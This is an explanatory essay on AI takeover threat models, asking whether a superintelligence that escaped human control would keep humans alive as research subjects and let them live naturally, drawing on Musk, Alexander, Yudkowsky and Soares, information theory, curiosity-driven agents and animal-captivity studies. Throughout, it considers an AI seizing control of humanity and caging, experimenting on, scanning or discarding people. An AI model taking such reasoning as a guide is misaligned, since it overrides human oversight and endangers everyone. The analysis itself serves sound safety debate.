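# Whether an AI that kept humans as a source of data would let them live naturally

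## The argument that an AI would keep humans because they are worth studying

Some people who expect AI systems to escape human control argue that humanity would survive anyway because humans are worth studying. They think a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, would lose something it values if humanity died out. They usually argue only for survival and say much less about how the survivors would live.

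A custodian AI (an AI with effective control over humanity that keeps at least some people alive) could study people by watching ordinary lives from a distance, by running experiments in settings where it fixed or varied what happened to the subjects, or by relying mainly on recordings and simulations and keeping only as many living people as those required. Which of these a research motive favours is largely a question about method. Human scientists have long experience of studying people and animals, which helps show what each method can find out but cannot be used to predict what an AI would want.

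### Musk's version of the claim

The best-known advocate of this argument is Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023. That July he explained how he meant to make its systems safe, and the blogger Scott Alexander quoted the explanation in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Musk wanted an AI that was "maximally curious". He thought an AI trying to understand the universe would be on humanity's side because humanity is "much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming a morality into the system because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and because he suspected that a model given a good character could easily flip to the opposite one.

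In February 2026 Musk defended the idea at greater length in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He tried to derive humanity's survival from xAI's mission, which is to understand the universe. Understanding requires minds, he argued, so an AI with that mission would want more minds and more kinds of mind. It would also be curious about where humanity is heading, so it would want humanity to continue. Patel doubted this last step, pointing out that humans are also trying to understand the universe but are not trying to expand the range of chimpanzees. Musk replied that people have set up protected zones for chimpanzees although they could have exterminated them. When Patel asked whether such protection was the best humans could hope for, Musk said that an AI with the right values would want human civilisation to expand.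 He thought the closest depiction of a good outcome was in Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which vastly superior machines look after a comfortable human society. He added that all this was a matter of probabilities.

Musk had compared humans with the rocks on Mars. Patel's main objection was that an AI would have more options than humans or rocks. It could make something else from the matter in human bodies, and he saw no reason why humans should be more interesting than everything else it could make. Musk replied that getting rid of humanity would yield material for only a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells, all much alike, while the AI would "lose the information associated with humanity" and never see how humanity might have developed.

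Patel has the stronger argument about what an AI would find most interesting. As he said, an AI need not build identical robots and could build a million different kinds. The point about resources helps Musk more, because it means humans don't have to be the most interesting thing to study. They only have to be worth the few resources they use, and Patel himself allowed that an AI might leave humans on Earth while the robots took other star systems. But keeping a few thousand people in a compound would use even less than leaving humanity on Earth, so an AI that kept humans because they needed few resources would have the same reason to prefer the compound.

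The point about loss doesn't distinguish between two kinds of information. An AI could in principle copy what people are like now, including their bodies, languages, habits and writings, and then have no further use for the originals. But it couldn't copy what humanity would do over the next thousand years, because no record of that exists yet. If anything in Musk's answer gives a curious AI a reason to keep humanity going, and perhaps not to interfere with it, it is this second kind of information.

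Musk returned to the chimpanzee comparison in October 2026, in an interview that opened a podcast series by his biographer Walter Isaacson. English coverage, such as Allen's *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (2026), focused on his remarks about public spending. Chinese outlets reported the comparison, but their versions differ. The technology site 快科技, in *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), reported Musk as saying that people do not normally go out of their way to interfere with chimpanzees in the forest, and that a superintelligence might have as little interest in controlling humans. The longer extracts in 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈* include a blunter remark that the AI would probably not care about humans at all. Of the three, only 虎嗅's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) mentions a nature reserve and an AI that observes from a distance, and its wording looks embellished compared with the others.

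The discrepancy matters because an AI that leaves people alone out of indifference, rather than because undisturbed people make better data, has no reason to watch them and no reason to hold back if it ever wants the land. Yet in the same interview, as 钛媒体 reported it, Musk also repeated that a curious AI would support humanity in order to see what humanity became. He seems to hold both views, but only the second relies on humans being worth studying.

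By December Musk had a third reason. On a podcast from the magazine *Tablet*, which the news site 凤凰网 covered in *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), he again compared future humans to a tribe of chimpanzees, but also called them civilisation's most reliable safety net. He reasoned that digital superintelligence has yet to prove itself dependable, while humans have a long record of coping with conditions on Earth. An AI that accepted this would want humans as a backup. Since a backup has to work when the main system fails, the AI would have reason to keep a society that can run itself, even if it had nothing left to learn about people.

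### Four steps from curiosity to natural lives

Musk's claim about curiosity, if it is to tell anyone how people would live, needs four steps:

1. The AI values information about humans.
2. Living humans are the best source of that information.
3. Natural lives, the kind that people run for themselves, are the best condition for collecting it.
4. All of this stays true for a long time.

Musk puts most of his effort into the first of these. His remark about lost information is a start on showing that the AI would need living humans, but he only suggests, through the protected zone and the forest, that it would need them to live naturally. He has also let slip a worry about how long the arrangement would last. When Isaacson asked about the idea that the world is a computer simulation, Musk answered, in the version from 钛媒体, that whoever ran such simulations would cut off the boring ones, so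 the important thing was not to become dull. By that reasoning, an AI that kept humans because they were interesting would stop keeping them once they became dull.

Each step can fail while the others hold. An AI might value information about humans but get it from brain scans. It might need living people but learn far more by experimenting on them than by watching them. Or it might leave everybody in peace for a century, then stop once it had learned what it wanted to know. People survive in the last two cases, at least for a while, so these might count as successes for the argument if only survival matters, but not if the question is whether people would live naturally.

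### Alexander's reply

Alexander summarized his July 2023 reply to Musk by saying that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this rarely ends well for the flies.

The longer version begins with an AI that does find humans interesting. Such an AI might find human suffering more interesting than flourishing. It might find both interesting, and let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group for comparison. Or it might keep people in tanks and prod them to see what happened. These possibilities all involve living people, so they count against the idea that natural lives are the best condition for study, but not against the idea that living humans are the best source of data.

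The control group is the most serious case, because there the AI is interested in exactly what Musk would want. A researcher who wants to know what makes people flourish has to study people who lack it, but it is less clear that the researcher has to put anyone in that position. People's fortunes already differ enormously without anyone arranging it, and an AI that did need an experiment would hardly need half the species for it. How far these differences could replace an experiment depends on what experiments can show that observation cannot.

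Alexander also doubted that studying an intact human society would be efficient. An AI might instead dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles, and then run simulations of people in contrived situations. He did not know whether the simulated people would be conscious, and he thought the AI would not care. If crude simulations took fewer resources, the AI might settle for those, with people reduced to something like the citizens in the computer game *SimCity*, who have little more than a few preferences about traffic.

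An AI that gave people good lives to see what such lives are like might also lose interest once it had found out. Alexander compares this to research on laboratory rats. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, observed the results, and gone back to tests such as how long a rat will struggle before it drowns. He suggested that after a thousand years of human flourishing, the AI might find a species of intelligent lizard-people more promising to study.

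An AI also might not share people's sense of what is interesting about humans. Alexander imagines that fingerprint formation turns out to be the most complex and unpredictable thing about humans, while food culture is a dull consequence of a few taste receptors. The AI then grows a trillion human fingers in vats and feeds everyone nutrient sludge. The example is deliberately silly, but it shows that even an AI with a sincere and lasting interest in humans would be interested in particular things about them, and that those things would determine humans' living conditions. Musk's use of the word "interesting" obscures this.

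Alexander ended this part by predicting that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan all humans, destroy the physical ones as an inconvenience, use the scans for many crude simulations and perhaps a few detailed ones, and then simulate a trillion other intelligent beings. Eventually it would take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator, which a congress of superintelligent AIs would cancel halfway through. The accelerator is a joke, but the scanning is meant seriously, and the rest of the prediction assumes that scans and simulations could replace people as objects of study. Alexander gave no argument for that assumption, and a superintelligence that found its simulations going wrong would have reason to want living humans again.

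Alexander also doubted that anyone could build a maximally curious AI. Developers shape an AI's conduct by reinforcement learning, which rewards some actions and penalises others, and many different goals can produce the same rewarded actions. An AI rewarded for whatever looks curious might uncover Mayan cities in Guatemala, send probes to the moons of Neptune and pass every test, yet have acquired a wish to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. It may be curious about things that exist and indifferent to things that do not exist yet, in which case it might forbid people to have children because they would complicate matters. If it measures interest by complexity as information theory defines it, it would find random noise more interesting than humans. Alexander conceded that the noise example was exaggerated, but he expected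 that some equally tedious object would satisfy most formal definitions of curiosity better than anything people would choose.

In practice, he worried that nobody could undo the mistake. Someone with an obedient AI can order it to be curious and then order it to stop if it starts vivisecting people, but someone who has made curiosity the AI's own goal has given up that power. He called understanding the universe an admirable goal, but objected to making it the whole plan.

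### Whether free people are ever the cheapest means

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that an AI would value information about humans at all. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the book's website, they point out that chess programs win without anything like a player's dedication or drive. A superintelligence could likewise learn about the world and test hypotheses without feeling fascinated. If it did have urges, those urges would probably look nothing like human ones. Even if one resembled an interest in fascinating things, the AI could build minds more fascinating than human minds, which is also Patel's objection.

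They respond the same way to the hope that an AI would keep humans as part of its history. It might preserve human brains, or store a digital file of how people's atoms were arranged, and treat that record as complete.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a developer could choose such a goal and install it. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* cites xAI's own chatbot, Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" and making antisemitic accusations after the company instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. This is good evidence that xAI could not get the behaviour it wanted from a chatbot. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would value, even by their own account, since they hold that the training of an immature system has little bearing on what a mature one will pursue.

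*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* makes a general argument about efficiency that applies even to an AI with some taste that humans do satisfy. It uses symmetry as a deliberately neutral example. An AI that valued symmetry would have some reason to keep humans, since their bodies are symmetrical and they make many symmetrical car wheels, but it could rearrange the same atoms into things more symmetrical than any human, or into factories that make symmetrical objects faster. Even if its notion of symmetry were peculiar enough to rank humans above everything else, the people now alive would not be the most symmetrical humans possible, so the AI would clone the best specimen or engineer better ones. It would also pack them together instead of letting them wander about, because it could store more of them that way.

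Egg farming is the real-world parallel. People want eggs and have no cheaper source than hens, so they keep hens in factory farms. Farmers have also bred chickens to lay faster and grow more meat, and some now cannot walk under the weight of their own breasts. Where hens are treated better, it is because somebody with a little power cares about them, and wanting eggs would never have produced that concern. People may even stop keeping farm animals, since companies are already trying to make beef without cows. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient means to anything else, and that an AI would have to care about people at least a little to keep them well. They explicitly apply this to an AI that values truth.

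This seems right as a reply to the vague hope that a nice-sounding goal will have nice consequences. It also weakens Musk's example of protected zones for chimpanzees, which probably exist more because people are fond of chimpanzees than because they need data from them. Researchers who wanted data have kept chimpanzees in laboratories.

An AI that wants to know how people behave needs people, or something that behaves as they would. It would learn nothing about this by turning people into spheres, as an AI that wanted symmetry might. It also has a reason not to cage them, since a woman in a cage may behave quite differently from how she would at home, whereas caging a hen doesn't stop its eggs from being eggs. This is the best reason to think that an AI with no kindness at all might still leave people to live their own lives. It applies only if the AI wants to know how people live when nobody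 interferes. An AI that wanted to know how the liver works could study people in cages.

The history of research methods can't settle whether an AI would care about information on humans, so this section assumes it would. The remaining disputes are over whether it would need living people, whether it would need them to live naturally, and for how long. Three terms from the human sciences help to state the problem.

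Ecological validity is how well behaviour in a study matches behaviour in the setting the researchers want to learn about. A memory test in a quiet laboratory may have high ecological validity for students revising in a library but very little for witnesses trying to recall a robbery.

An observer effect is a change in behaviour caused by being watched or by believing that one is watched. It can therefore occur when no one is watching, and a well-hidden observer can avoid causing it.

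Unmanipulated behaviour is what people do when the researcher changes nothing in their lives. It includes what they do in a famine or an epidemic, because bringing them food or medicine would change their lives.

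## What an AI would want to learn, and when it would have learned enough

An AI would value unmanipulated human behaviour as data only if it had questions that such behaviour could answer. It might study humans for at least five reasons: to predict or manage the people it holds, to understand its own origins, to guess what alien civilisations are like, to build a general theory of minds, or to satisfy its curiosity. These aims need different data, and an AI could learn enough for some of them much sooner than for others.

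### What data each aim needs

An AI with people in its charge has to predict them, at least well enough to feed them and to notice a revolt. For this it needs data on those particular people, in whatever conditions it keeps them. If they live in a compound, observations made there have perfect ecological validity, because the compound is the setting the AI wants to know about. The need to manage people can't explain why the AI keeps them, since an AI without humans has none to manage. It also gives the AI a reason to make people more predictable, as prison governors do with locked doors and fixed mealtimes, because that may be easier than understanding them.

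An AI that wanted to understand its own origins would mostly study the past, through company records, source code, its training text, and the archives and fossils that show how people able to build it came to exist. The engineers would be useful as witnesses, but only while they were alive. People born two centuries later would know nothing about the AI's beginnings that the archives didn't already contain. The AI might still want them as examples of the species that built it, but studying their bodies and brains might serve that purpose as well as observing their daily lives.

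An AI building a general theory of minds would learn more from varied minds than from many similar ones, and human minds are much alike compared with all possible minds. After studying billions of humans, it might learn more from an octopus, or from an artificial mind that differed from a human one in a single respect, than from another human. Among humans, the unusual ones might teach it the most. Neurologists learned a great deal about ordinary memory from a few patients who had lost theirs. The AI would want to change one thing about a mind and see what else changes, and ordinary lives seldom offer that.

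Curiosity is the motive most compatible with letting people live naturally, because an AI could be curious about how humanity turns out, as Musk mentions. But it could equally be curious about fingerprints, as in Alexander's example. Curiosity also has no obvious end point. An AI that studies people for some further purpose can stop when another fact would no longer change what it does, but one that values knowledge for itself has no such reason to stop. It may still come to find something else more interesting than people.

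### Humans as a clue to aliens

Guessing what aliens are like could matter even to an AI that cares nothing for humans, though it sounds the most far-fetched of the five. In 2012 Kaj Sotala was collecting arguments for a survey, later published as Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), and asked readers online for versions of the claim that AIs will always need something humans have and will therefore preserve them. One participant replied that many superintelligences would intensely study and simulate their own history to work out what kinds of aliens they might meet. The participant thought this would hold even for an AI that wanted only as many gold atoms as possible, though not for every AI that people were likely to build. Hostile aliens could threaten any goal, including that one. The participant also thought humans offered so much evidence about aliens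 that an AI would need billions of years to exhaust it.

Others thought that one generation, which is hardly any time to an AI, would supply more than enough data. A better objection was that even if humans were an inexhaustible source of data, they would also have to be the best use of the AI's next unit of resources, and it would have alternatives. It could study other AIs, which would exist anyway and would be better evidence about aliens if AIs usually replace the species that build them. It could also study other animals or design new forms of life to test particular ideas. If it did want humans, it could raise or simulate some and put them through many situations, whereas human history has run only once.

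Sotala and Yampolskiy make a similar point about the hope that AIs would keep humans as trading partners, since an AI might get rid of humans and trade with something better. Their example is British horses, of which 3.25 million were working in 1901 and fewer than two million in 1924, after the internal combustion engine had taken over much of their work. Every horse could have stayed employed at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have covered its feed. Likewise, an AI could go on learning from human research subjects forever and still not learn enough to justify keeping them, unless keeping them took almost no resources.

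The advocate of the alien argument answered that history is irreplaceable once lost, but also thought that an AI would probably manage to back it up. With the past backed up, the AI would need living humans only to observe future history. An AI that wants to learn about alien civilisations needs examples of civilisations, and humanity is one example however many people belong to it. Watching humans for another million years would only add data about the same example. Humanity would also be untypical after the takeover, because aliens who have yet to build a superintelligence are unlikely to be living under one built by others. To see how a species behaves before it builds AI, the custodian AI would have to found many separate societies and hide from them. Those societies might run undisturbed for centuries, but their people would face the famines and child mortality of those centuries.

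One critic in the discussion expected something like this. The critic wrote that an AI's wish to predict aliens would not protect the length or quality of anyone's life, and that it suggested short lives at historical standards of living. Predicting aliens would also use only a tiny part of an interstellar civilisation's resources, because each further effort would produce fewer insights, and even fewer that the AI could act on. The advocate did not strongly object to experiments that created living humans.

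An AI might also want data about humans to trade with aliens. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, a later essay, mainly argues that an AI might treat its makers well so that other civilisations would trust it, but adds that humanity's evolution and culture might be "unique data" to trade with them. The essay leaves open when humanity would stop being valuable to the AI. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine such a trade with no human survivors. The AI keeps a record of the humans who once lived, and distant aliens buy a copy and run digital people in a kind of zoo. An AI with data to sell may well prefer a record to living humans, because it can sell the same record many times.

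### How much the next observation adds

Whether one generation is enough is partly a matter of arithmetic. Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p stands for the probability that the AI gives to each possible answer, and the sum runs over all the answers. Two equally likely answers make one bit of uncertainty, eight make three bits, and certainty makes none. Information gain is the expected drop in uncertainty about a question after an observation or experiment:

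information gain = H(before) − expected H(after)

It has to be an expected value because the AI must decide whether to look before it knows what it will see.

Suppose the AI thinks that people in a certain town return lost wallets either nine times in ten or one time in ten, and finds both equally likely. It starts with one bit of uncertainty. Whether it sees somebody return a wallet or keep one, it becomes 90% sure of the corresponding answer, which leaves 0.47 bits. The first observation gives it 0.53 bits of information, and a second gives it about 0.21 on average. However long the AI watches, it can't gain more than the one bit it was missing.

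Most questions about people have more than two possible answers. Let the AI ask for the exact share of people who return wallets, and suppose that this share never changes. The error in its estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so it has to watch four times as many people to halve the error, and halving the error is worth one bit. After n observations it has learned about

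½ log₂ n + c

bits, where c depends on what it believed at the start and does not grow with n. Leaving c aside, a thousand observations give about 5 bits and a billion give about 15. The first thousand people teach the AI half as much as the remaining 999,999,000.

If each of the roughly eight billion people now alive supplied one observation of a fixed quantity, the AI would have between 16 and 17 bits of information about it. A second generation of the same size would add half a bit, and a billion years of such generations would bring the total to about 29 bits. The AI would therefore learn less in those billion years than it had from the first generation, so the people who thought one generation sufficient were nearly right about fixed quantities.

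Human behaviour presumably depends on more than one quantity. *Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001) shows that when a pattern has K unknown quantities, the total information about it grows as (K/2) log₂ n. With a million unknowns that is a lot of information, but a second generation would add only about 3%.

The formula holds only while observations far outnumber unknowns, which may not be true of brains. Bialek and colleagues estimate that the part of a brain that recognises objects has about five billion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A person who learns to recognise objects over ten waking years, moving their eyes three times a second, gets at most about a billion examples. In cases like this, the researchers expect the total learned to grow as a power of the number of observations, such as its square root. With a square root, each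 doubling of the observations would add 41% to the total, and the AI would learn thousands of times as much from a billion years of people as from the first generation.

Some evidence suggests that language belongs in this richer class. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed English speakers the beginnings of passages and counted how many guesses they needed to get the next letter. A 1990 reanalysis found that seeing more of a passage kept helping them for much longer than Shannon had thought, and that the total benefit grew roughly as the square root of the passage's length. Later work on long texts such as *Moby-Dick* found the same pattern. If human behaviour resembles language in this respect, one generation would be far from enough to learn everything. But each new observation would still teach the AI less than the one before, so how long it kept studying humans would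 still depend on how they compared with other subjects.

This assumes the AI is studying individuals. If it studies how societies respond to the invention of printing, eight billion people amount to very few observations.

### New events and new knowledge

The wallet example also assumes that the share never changes, but human societies change constantly. If the share took a new value in every generation, the AI would have to learn it again each time, and a thousand observations per generation would bring another five bits. Learning about a fixed law slows down, but a changing society keeps producing information that nobody could have had before. This gives Musk's point about lost information its force.

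Whether the AI gains anything by knowing those answers is a separate question. A fair coin also produces a new bit with every toss, for as long as anyone cares to toss it. Someone who already knows that the coin is fair learns nothing from the millionth toss that would help to predict the next one. Bialek and colleagues separate the two kinds of information. They write the total information in a record of length T as

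S(T) = S₀T + S₁(T)

The first term grows in proportion to the length of the record and consists of detail that doesn't help predict the future, like the coin tosses. The second, which they call predictive information, is the amount that the past reveals about the future. It always grows more slowly than the first, so its share of the whole shrinks towards zero as the record gets longer. They call this a law of diminishing returns, and report a senior colleague's comment that it is a reason to change fields before becoming too expert.

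They illustrate the difference with simulations of three rows of tiny magnets, each a billion magnets long, with every magnet pointing up or down. In the first row, every magnet pulls on its neighbour with the same fixed strength. Only the last magnet helps to predict the next, so observing more of the row doesn't help. In the second, the strength takes a new random value every 400,000 magnets, so an observer has to keep estimating the current value, and predictive information grows logarithmically. In the third, magnets also pull on others far away. Observing more of the row keeps revealing weaker and weaker connections, so predictive information grows as a power law. All three rows produce new ups and downs at a steady rate, and an observer who counted only new events would see no important difference.

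The same distinction applies to the changing wallet share. If each generation's share is a fresh random draw, knowing it helps the AI predict people only while that generation lasts. To predict later generations, the AI can use how the share tends to vary, but each generation gives it only one observation of that. At 25 years each, a thousand generations take 25,000 years and yield about five bits. This gives some support to the billions of years in the 2012 discussion, since an AI watching only one society would learn slowly about how societies change. But an AI that wanted answers sooner could found a thousand isolated societies and have its thousand observations within a generation. It would have more reason to divide people into many small groups than to leave one humanity alone on Earth.

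A real society offers more to learn than a series of coin tosses, because many of the new things it produces have patterns that last. A new religion or kind of market can shape behaviour for centuries, and anyone who has studied it can predict a good deal about the people involved. So there may be something new to learn for as long as people keep inventing. But a custodian AI that doesn't otherwise need to predict people gets no practical benefit from knowing their latest customs.

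Bialek and colleagues are thinking of animals that need information in order to act, and they write that "nonpredictive information is useless to the organism." An AI might instead value a complete record of events for its own sake, much as people read history partly to find out what happened. It would then never run out of human events to record, but it would never run out of falling raindrops to record either. To prefer the human events, it would need an interest in human affairs in particular, and a general wish to know things would not give it that.

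### Curiosity as compression

Jürgen Schmidhuber's first design for a curious machine, from 1990, rewarded a program for prediction errors, on the assumption that it would learn wherever its predictions were bad. By 1991 he had seen that such a program runs into the noise problem. It seeks out randomness because it can always be wrong about it. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes his solution. The machine stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode the record. Any regularity makes a shorter encoding possible, as the law of gravity does for a long list of observations of falling apples. The machine's reward is the number of bits it has just saved.

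An AI of this kind might need 1,000 bits to record a family's week. After noticing that the family always shops on Saturday, it might need only 900, and it earns a reward of 100. The next Saturday earns it nothing, because it has already used that regularity. Schmidhuber therefore defines interest as the steepness of the learning curve. If B stands for how compressible something has become to a particular observer, its interest at any moment is the rate at which B is rising:

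I = dB/dt

A dark room is boring because it is already perfectly predictable, and a screen of white noise is boring because it never becomes predictable. In his account, the same is true of music. People tire of a song they have just heard ten times, and dislike one so strange that they can find no pattern in it. They enjoy an unfamiliar song that they can learn, until they have learned it.

Under this model, the machine could lose interest in people because it has come to understand them, or because it has decided that whatever is left is noise. Schmidhuber also describes it as getting bored with things that take more effort to compress than others, so the objection about the best use of resources is already part of the model. Since the machine keeps its whole history, some of its later progress could come from old recordings.

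How interesting something is also depends on the observer. The digits of π look random to a program that only counts how often each digit occurs, but a short program can generate all of them. A superintelligence might likewise find patterns in people where human psychologists see only noise. People would then interest it for longer than human psychology suggests, though it would also learn each pattern faster.

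A population that kept inventing languages, games and kinds of music would go on producing new learnable patterns, while people in tanks would produce very few. This is the model's best case for natural lives. But the rest of the universe also contains patterns to learn, and Schmidhuber doesn't expect humans to hold most AIs' interest. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* he wrote that some AIs would remain fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", while most would be more interested in what space has to offer. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode he said that AIs would begin by wanting to understand life and the history of human civilisation, lose interest once they did, and eventually find other AIs the most interesting source of information.

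Yudkowsky and Soares think even this is too hopeful. In *Taking the AI's Perspective* they object to Schmidhuber's idea that an AI seeking simple explanations would be good to have around. They suspect he noticed that such an AI could get a little of what it wanted by being friendly, and did not ask what else it could do. That seems a fair criticism of the idea that the AI would be friendly, but his prediction that its interest would fade doesn't depend on that idea.

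### Agents that seek only knowledge

Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) went further and described an agent whose only goal is to explore its world, with no teacher and no outside rewards. The agent assigns a probability to every world that a computer program could generate and revises those probabilities as observations come in. It prefers actions that lead to observations it thought unlikely. This works well in a world without chance, because each possible world allows only one next observation, so a surprising observation rules out all the worlds that would have produced a different one.

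When a world has chance in it, an agent can be surprised without learning anything. Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013), in the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that the 2011 agent might mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, designed a later agent for worlds with chance in them, which avoids this defect by seeking information gain about which world it is in. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares the definitions of the two agents and notes that they coincide when every possible world is deterministic.

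The wallet example shows why the 2013 agent ignores the television. Suppose each dot of static is equally likely to be black or white in every world the agent considers. A dot then carries one bit of surprise but no information gain, because it doesn't change the agent's probabilities. The first wallet also carries one bit of surprise, but 0.53 bits of it are information gain. The 2011 agent would find the two equally attractive, while the 2013 agent would watch the wallet. Once both agents are nearly certain that the townspeople return nine wallets in ten, each further wallet brings an average surprise of 0.47 bits and almost no information gain. The 2011 agent now prefers the static, and the 2013 agent has almost no reason to watch either.

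Neither agent offers people much security. An AI like the 2011 agent would never lose interest in people for lack of surprises, but anything more random would distract it, and it would want the people it kept for their surprises to behave as erratically as possible. An AI like the 2013 agent would be interested in people only until it had learned what they could teach it. Orseau expected it to be less single-minded than its predecessor, leaving one source of information to explore others and eventually coming back. Humans could therefore be neglected for long periods before it studied them again.

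How far ahead the agent looks would also matter. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both agents maximise what they learn up to a fixed time. An agent close to that time would have no use for what people's great-grandchildren might do, and might as well dissect the people it had. One with a million years left would have more reason to keep a slow source of information going.

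Orseau makes two further points that favour leaving people some freedom. The first is that seeking knowledge is different from seeking perfect prediction. An AI that only wanted to predict people perfectly could succeed by making their lives uniform or by killing them. But an agent in a trap where every observation is the same learns nothing, even though it can predict everything it will see, and Orseau's agents give such a state no value. The second point is that an agent can't manufacture knowledge for itself, because it already knows whatever it would put into the world, so an AI that wrote a script for a town would learn nothing from watching people follow it.

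So an AI that values knowledge has some reason not to run people's lives in detail. But if it intervenes without knowing how people will respond, it learns something from their response. Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. For an AI with people in its power, those actions include everything it could do to them. To predict the results, it would have to learn how people respond to interference, and watching them live undisturbed might not teach it that.

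## What artificial conditions distort

An AI that wanted to learn how people respond to interference could do so most conveniently in a compound, where it would control what happened to them. But how people behave in a compound might not reveal much about how they behave elsewhere. Researchers who study animals and humans have long faced this problem, and biologists have sometimes generalized wrongly from artificial conditions.

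### Captive wolves

In the 1940s the Swiss zoologist Rudolf Schenkel watched wolves in the Basel zoo and described packs in which rivals fought for rank beneath an "alpha" male and female. The American biologist L. David Mech helped spread this picture in a successful book on wolves, but he has since renounced it, according to Gizmodo's *Why Everything You Know About Wolf Packs Is Wrong*.

Mech (1999), in *Alpha Status, Dominance, and Division of Labor in Wolf Packs*, explained why findings from captive wolves misrepresent wild packs. Keepers usually formed captive packs by putting together wolves from various places. These strangers could not leave, and they sorted themselves into ranks, as Mech thinks most species would. A wild pack is usually a family, made up of a breeding pair and their young from the last one to three years. Nearly all the young leave before they are three, find mates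 and start new packs. Over 13 summers, Mech watched a pack on Ellesmere Island, in the Canadian Arctic, from as close as a metre and never saw a contest for dominance. He wrote that applying the captive findings to wild packs was like studying human families in refugee camps.

The behavior Schenkel saw was real. Mech's wild wolves also crouched, cringed and rolled over for one another, but nearly always the young gave way to their parents, or the mother to the father. Captivity had changed whom Schenkel's wolves lived with, which made a gesture from family life look like the outcome of a power struggle. Schenkel considered that a pack might be a family, but only in a footnote. The mistake lasted for decades partly because people had persecuted wolves so heavily that wild ones were hard to watch.

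Mech's own evidence comes from summers in one place, and he accepted that there might be fierce rivalry during the mating season in the few packs with several breeding females. He also did not leave the wolves entirely alone. He once threw the father a hare to see what would happen, and the mother snatched it out of the father's mouth.

According to *Ethological Constraints and Welfare-Related Bias in Laboratory Mice* (2026), wild house mice deal with social stress by avoiding one another or moving away, and cages prevent both. Anyone who studies conflict in caged mice may therefore be studying animals that can't end it in their usual way.

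### Laboratory mice

Cages also change animals' bodies. Laboratory mice live in very clean conditions, and immunologists suspected that this left them with immune systems unlike those of any free-living mammal, including humans. Rosshart, Herz and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in *Laboratory mice born to wild mice have natural microbiota* by implanting embryos of a standard laboratory strain in wild mice. The pups, called wildlings, had laboratory genes but picked up a microbiome (the bacteria, fungi and viruses that live in and on a body) much like that of wild mice. This microbiome lasted for at least five generations. GEN's *Microbiomes of Lab Mice Take a Walk on the Wild Side* reports that it also recovered within two weeks after a course of antibiotics that permanently disrupted the microbes of ordinary laboratory mice.

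Rosshart and colleagues then tested on wildlings two treatments that had worked in laboratory mice but failed in people. The first was an antibody that stimulates CD28, a protein on the immune system's T cells. In laboratory mice it multiplied the T cells that calm inflammation, so it looked promising against autoimmune disease. In 2006 it nearly killed the first six volunteers by setting off a violent inflammatory reaction, according to Live Science's *Lab mice that 'touch grass' are less anxious*. In the wildlings it also caused inflammation and did not multiply the calming T cells. The second treatment blocked an inflammatory signal called TNF during septic shock. It saved laboratory mice from a lethal dose of bacterial toxin but did not save the wildlings.

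Wildlings might have prevented both failed trials, as the researchers suggested, but the team tested only drugs already known to have failed. A mouse in which every drug failed would have passed the same test, so wildlings also need to respond well to drugs that work in people. Microbes also may not fully explain why mice didn't predict the first drug's failure. *Humanizing a CD28 signaling domain affects CD8 activation, exhaustion and stem-like precursors* (2025) reports that one genetic change, which made mice's CD28 act more like the human version, caused them to lose weight and become inflamed after a similar antibody.

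Earlier work by Rosshart's team gives better evidence that the microbes themselves matter. *Genomic, microbial and environmental standardization in animal experimentation limiting immunological discovery* describes how the team bred laboratory mice that carried the gut microbes of either wild or laboratory mice, then infected them with influenza. After 18 days, 92% of those with wild microbes were alive, compared with 17% of those with laboratory microbes.

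More recent studies have moved laboratory mice outdoors. *Transfer to a naturalistic setting restructures fear responses in laboratory mice* (Zipple, Loflin and Kuo, 2025) describes a standard anxiety test that uses a raised maze with two walled arms and two open ones. Caged mice explore the open arms once and then mostly avoid them. The Cornell University researchers released mice into a large outdoor enclosure with grass and soil, 44 of them according to NDTV's *Researchers Release Dozens Of Laboratory Mice Into The Wild*. These mice explored the open arms as much on later visits as on the first, and mice that had already acquired the fear lost it after a week outside. Scientists had regularly used this fear to measure how well anxiety drugs work, yet it seems to depend largely on the cage.

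Captivity may distort even data on the liver, which the opening section gave as an example of something an AI could study in caged people. *Ecological Realism Accelerates Epigenetic Aging in Mice* (Zipple, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared livers from 41 mice that had lived outdoors since infancy with livers from 20 laboratory mice. It measured methylation, chemical tags on DNA that build up at some sites and disappear at others as an animal ages. The rates of change at different sites had a correlation of 0.77 between the two groups, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so the laboratory mice were a fairly good guide to which sites change quickly. They were a much worse guide to how quickly, because sites that gained tags did so about 94% faster outdoors, and sites that lost them did so 28% faster. The laboratory mice came from a different institution, which could explain some of the difference,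 and nobody yet knows whether the outdoor mice also fell ill or declined sooner.

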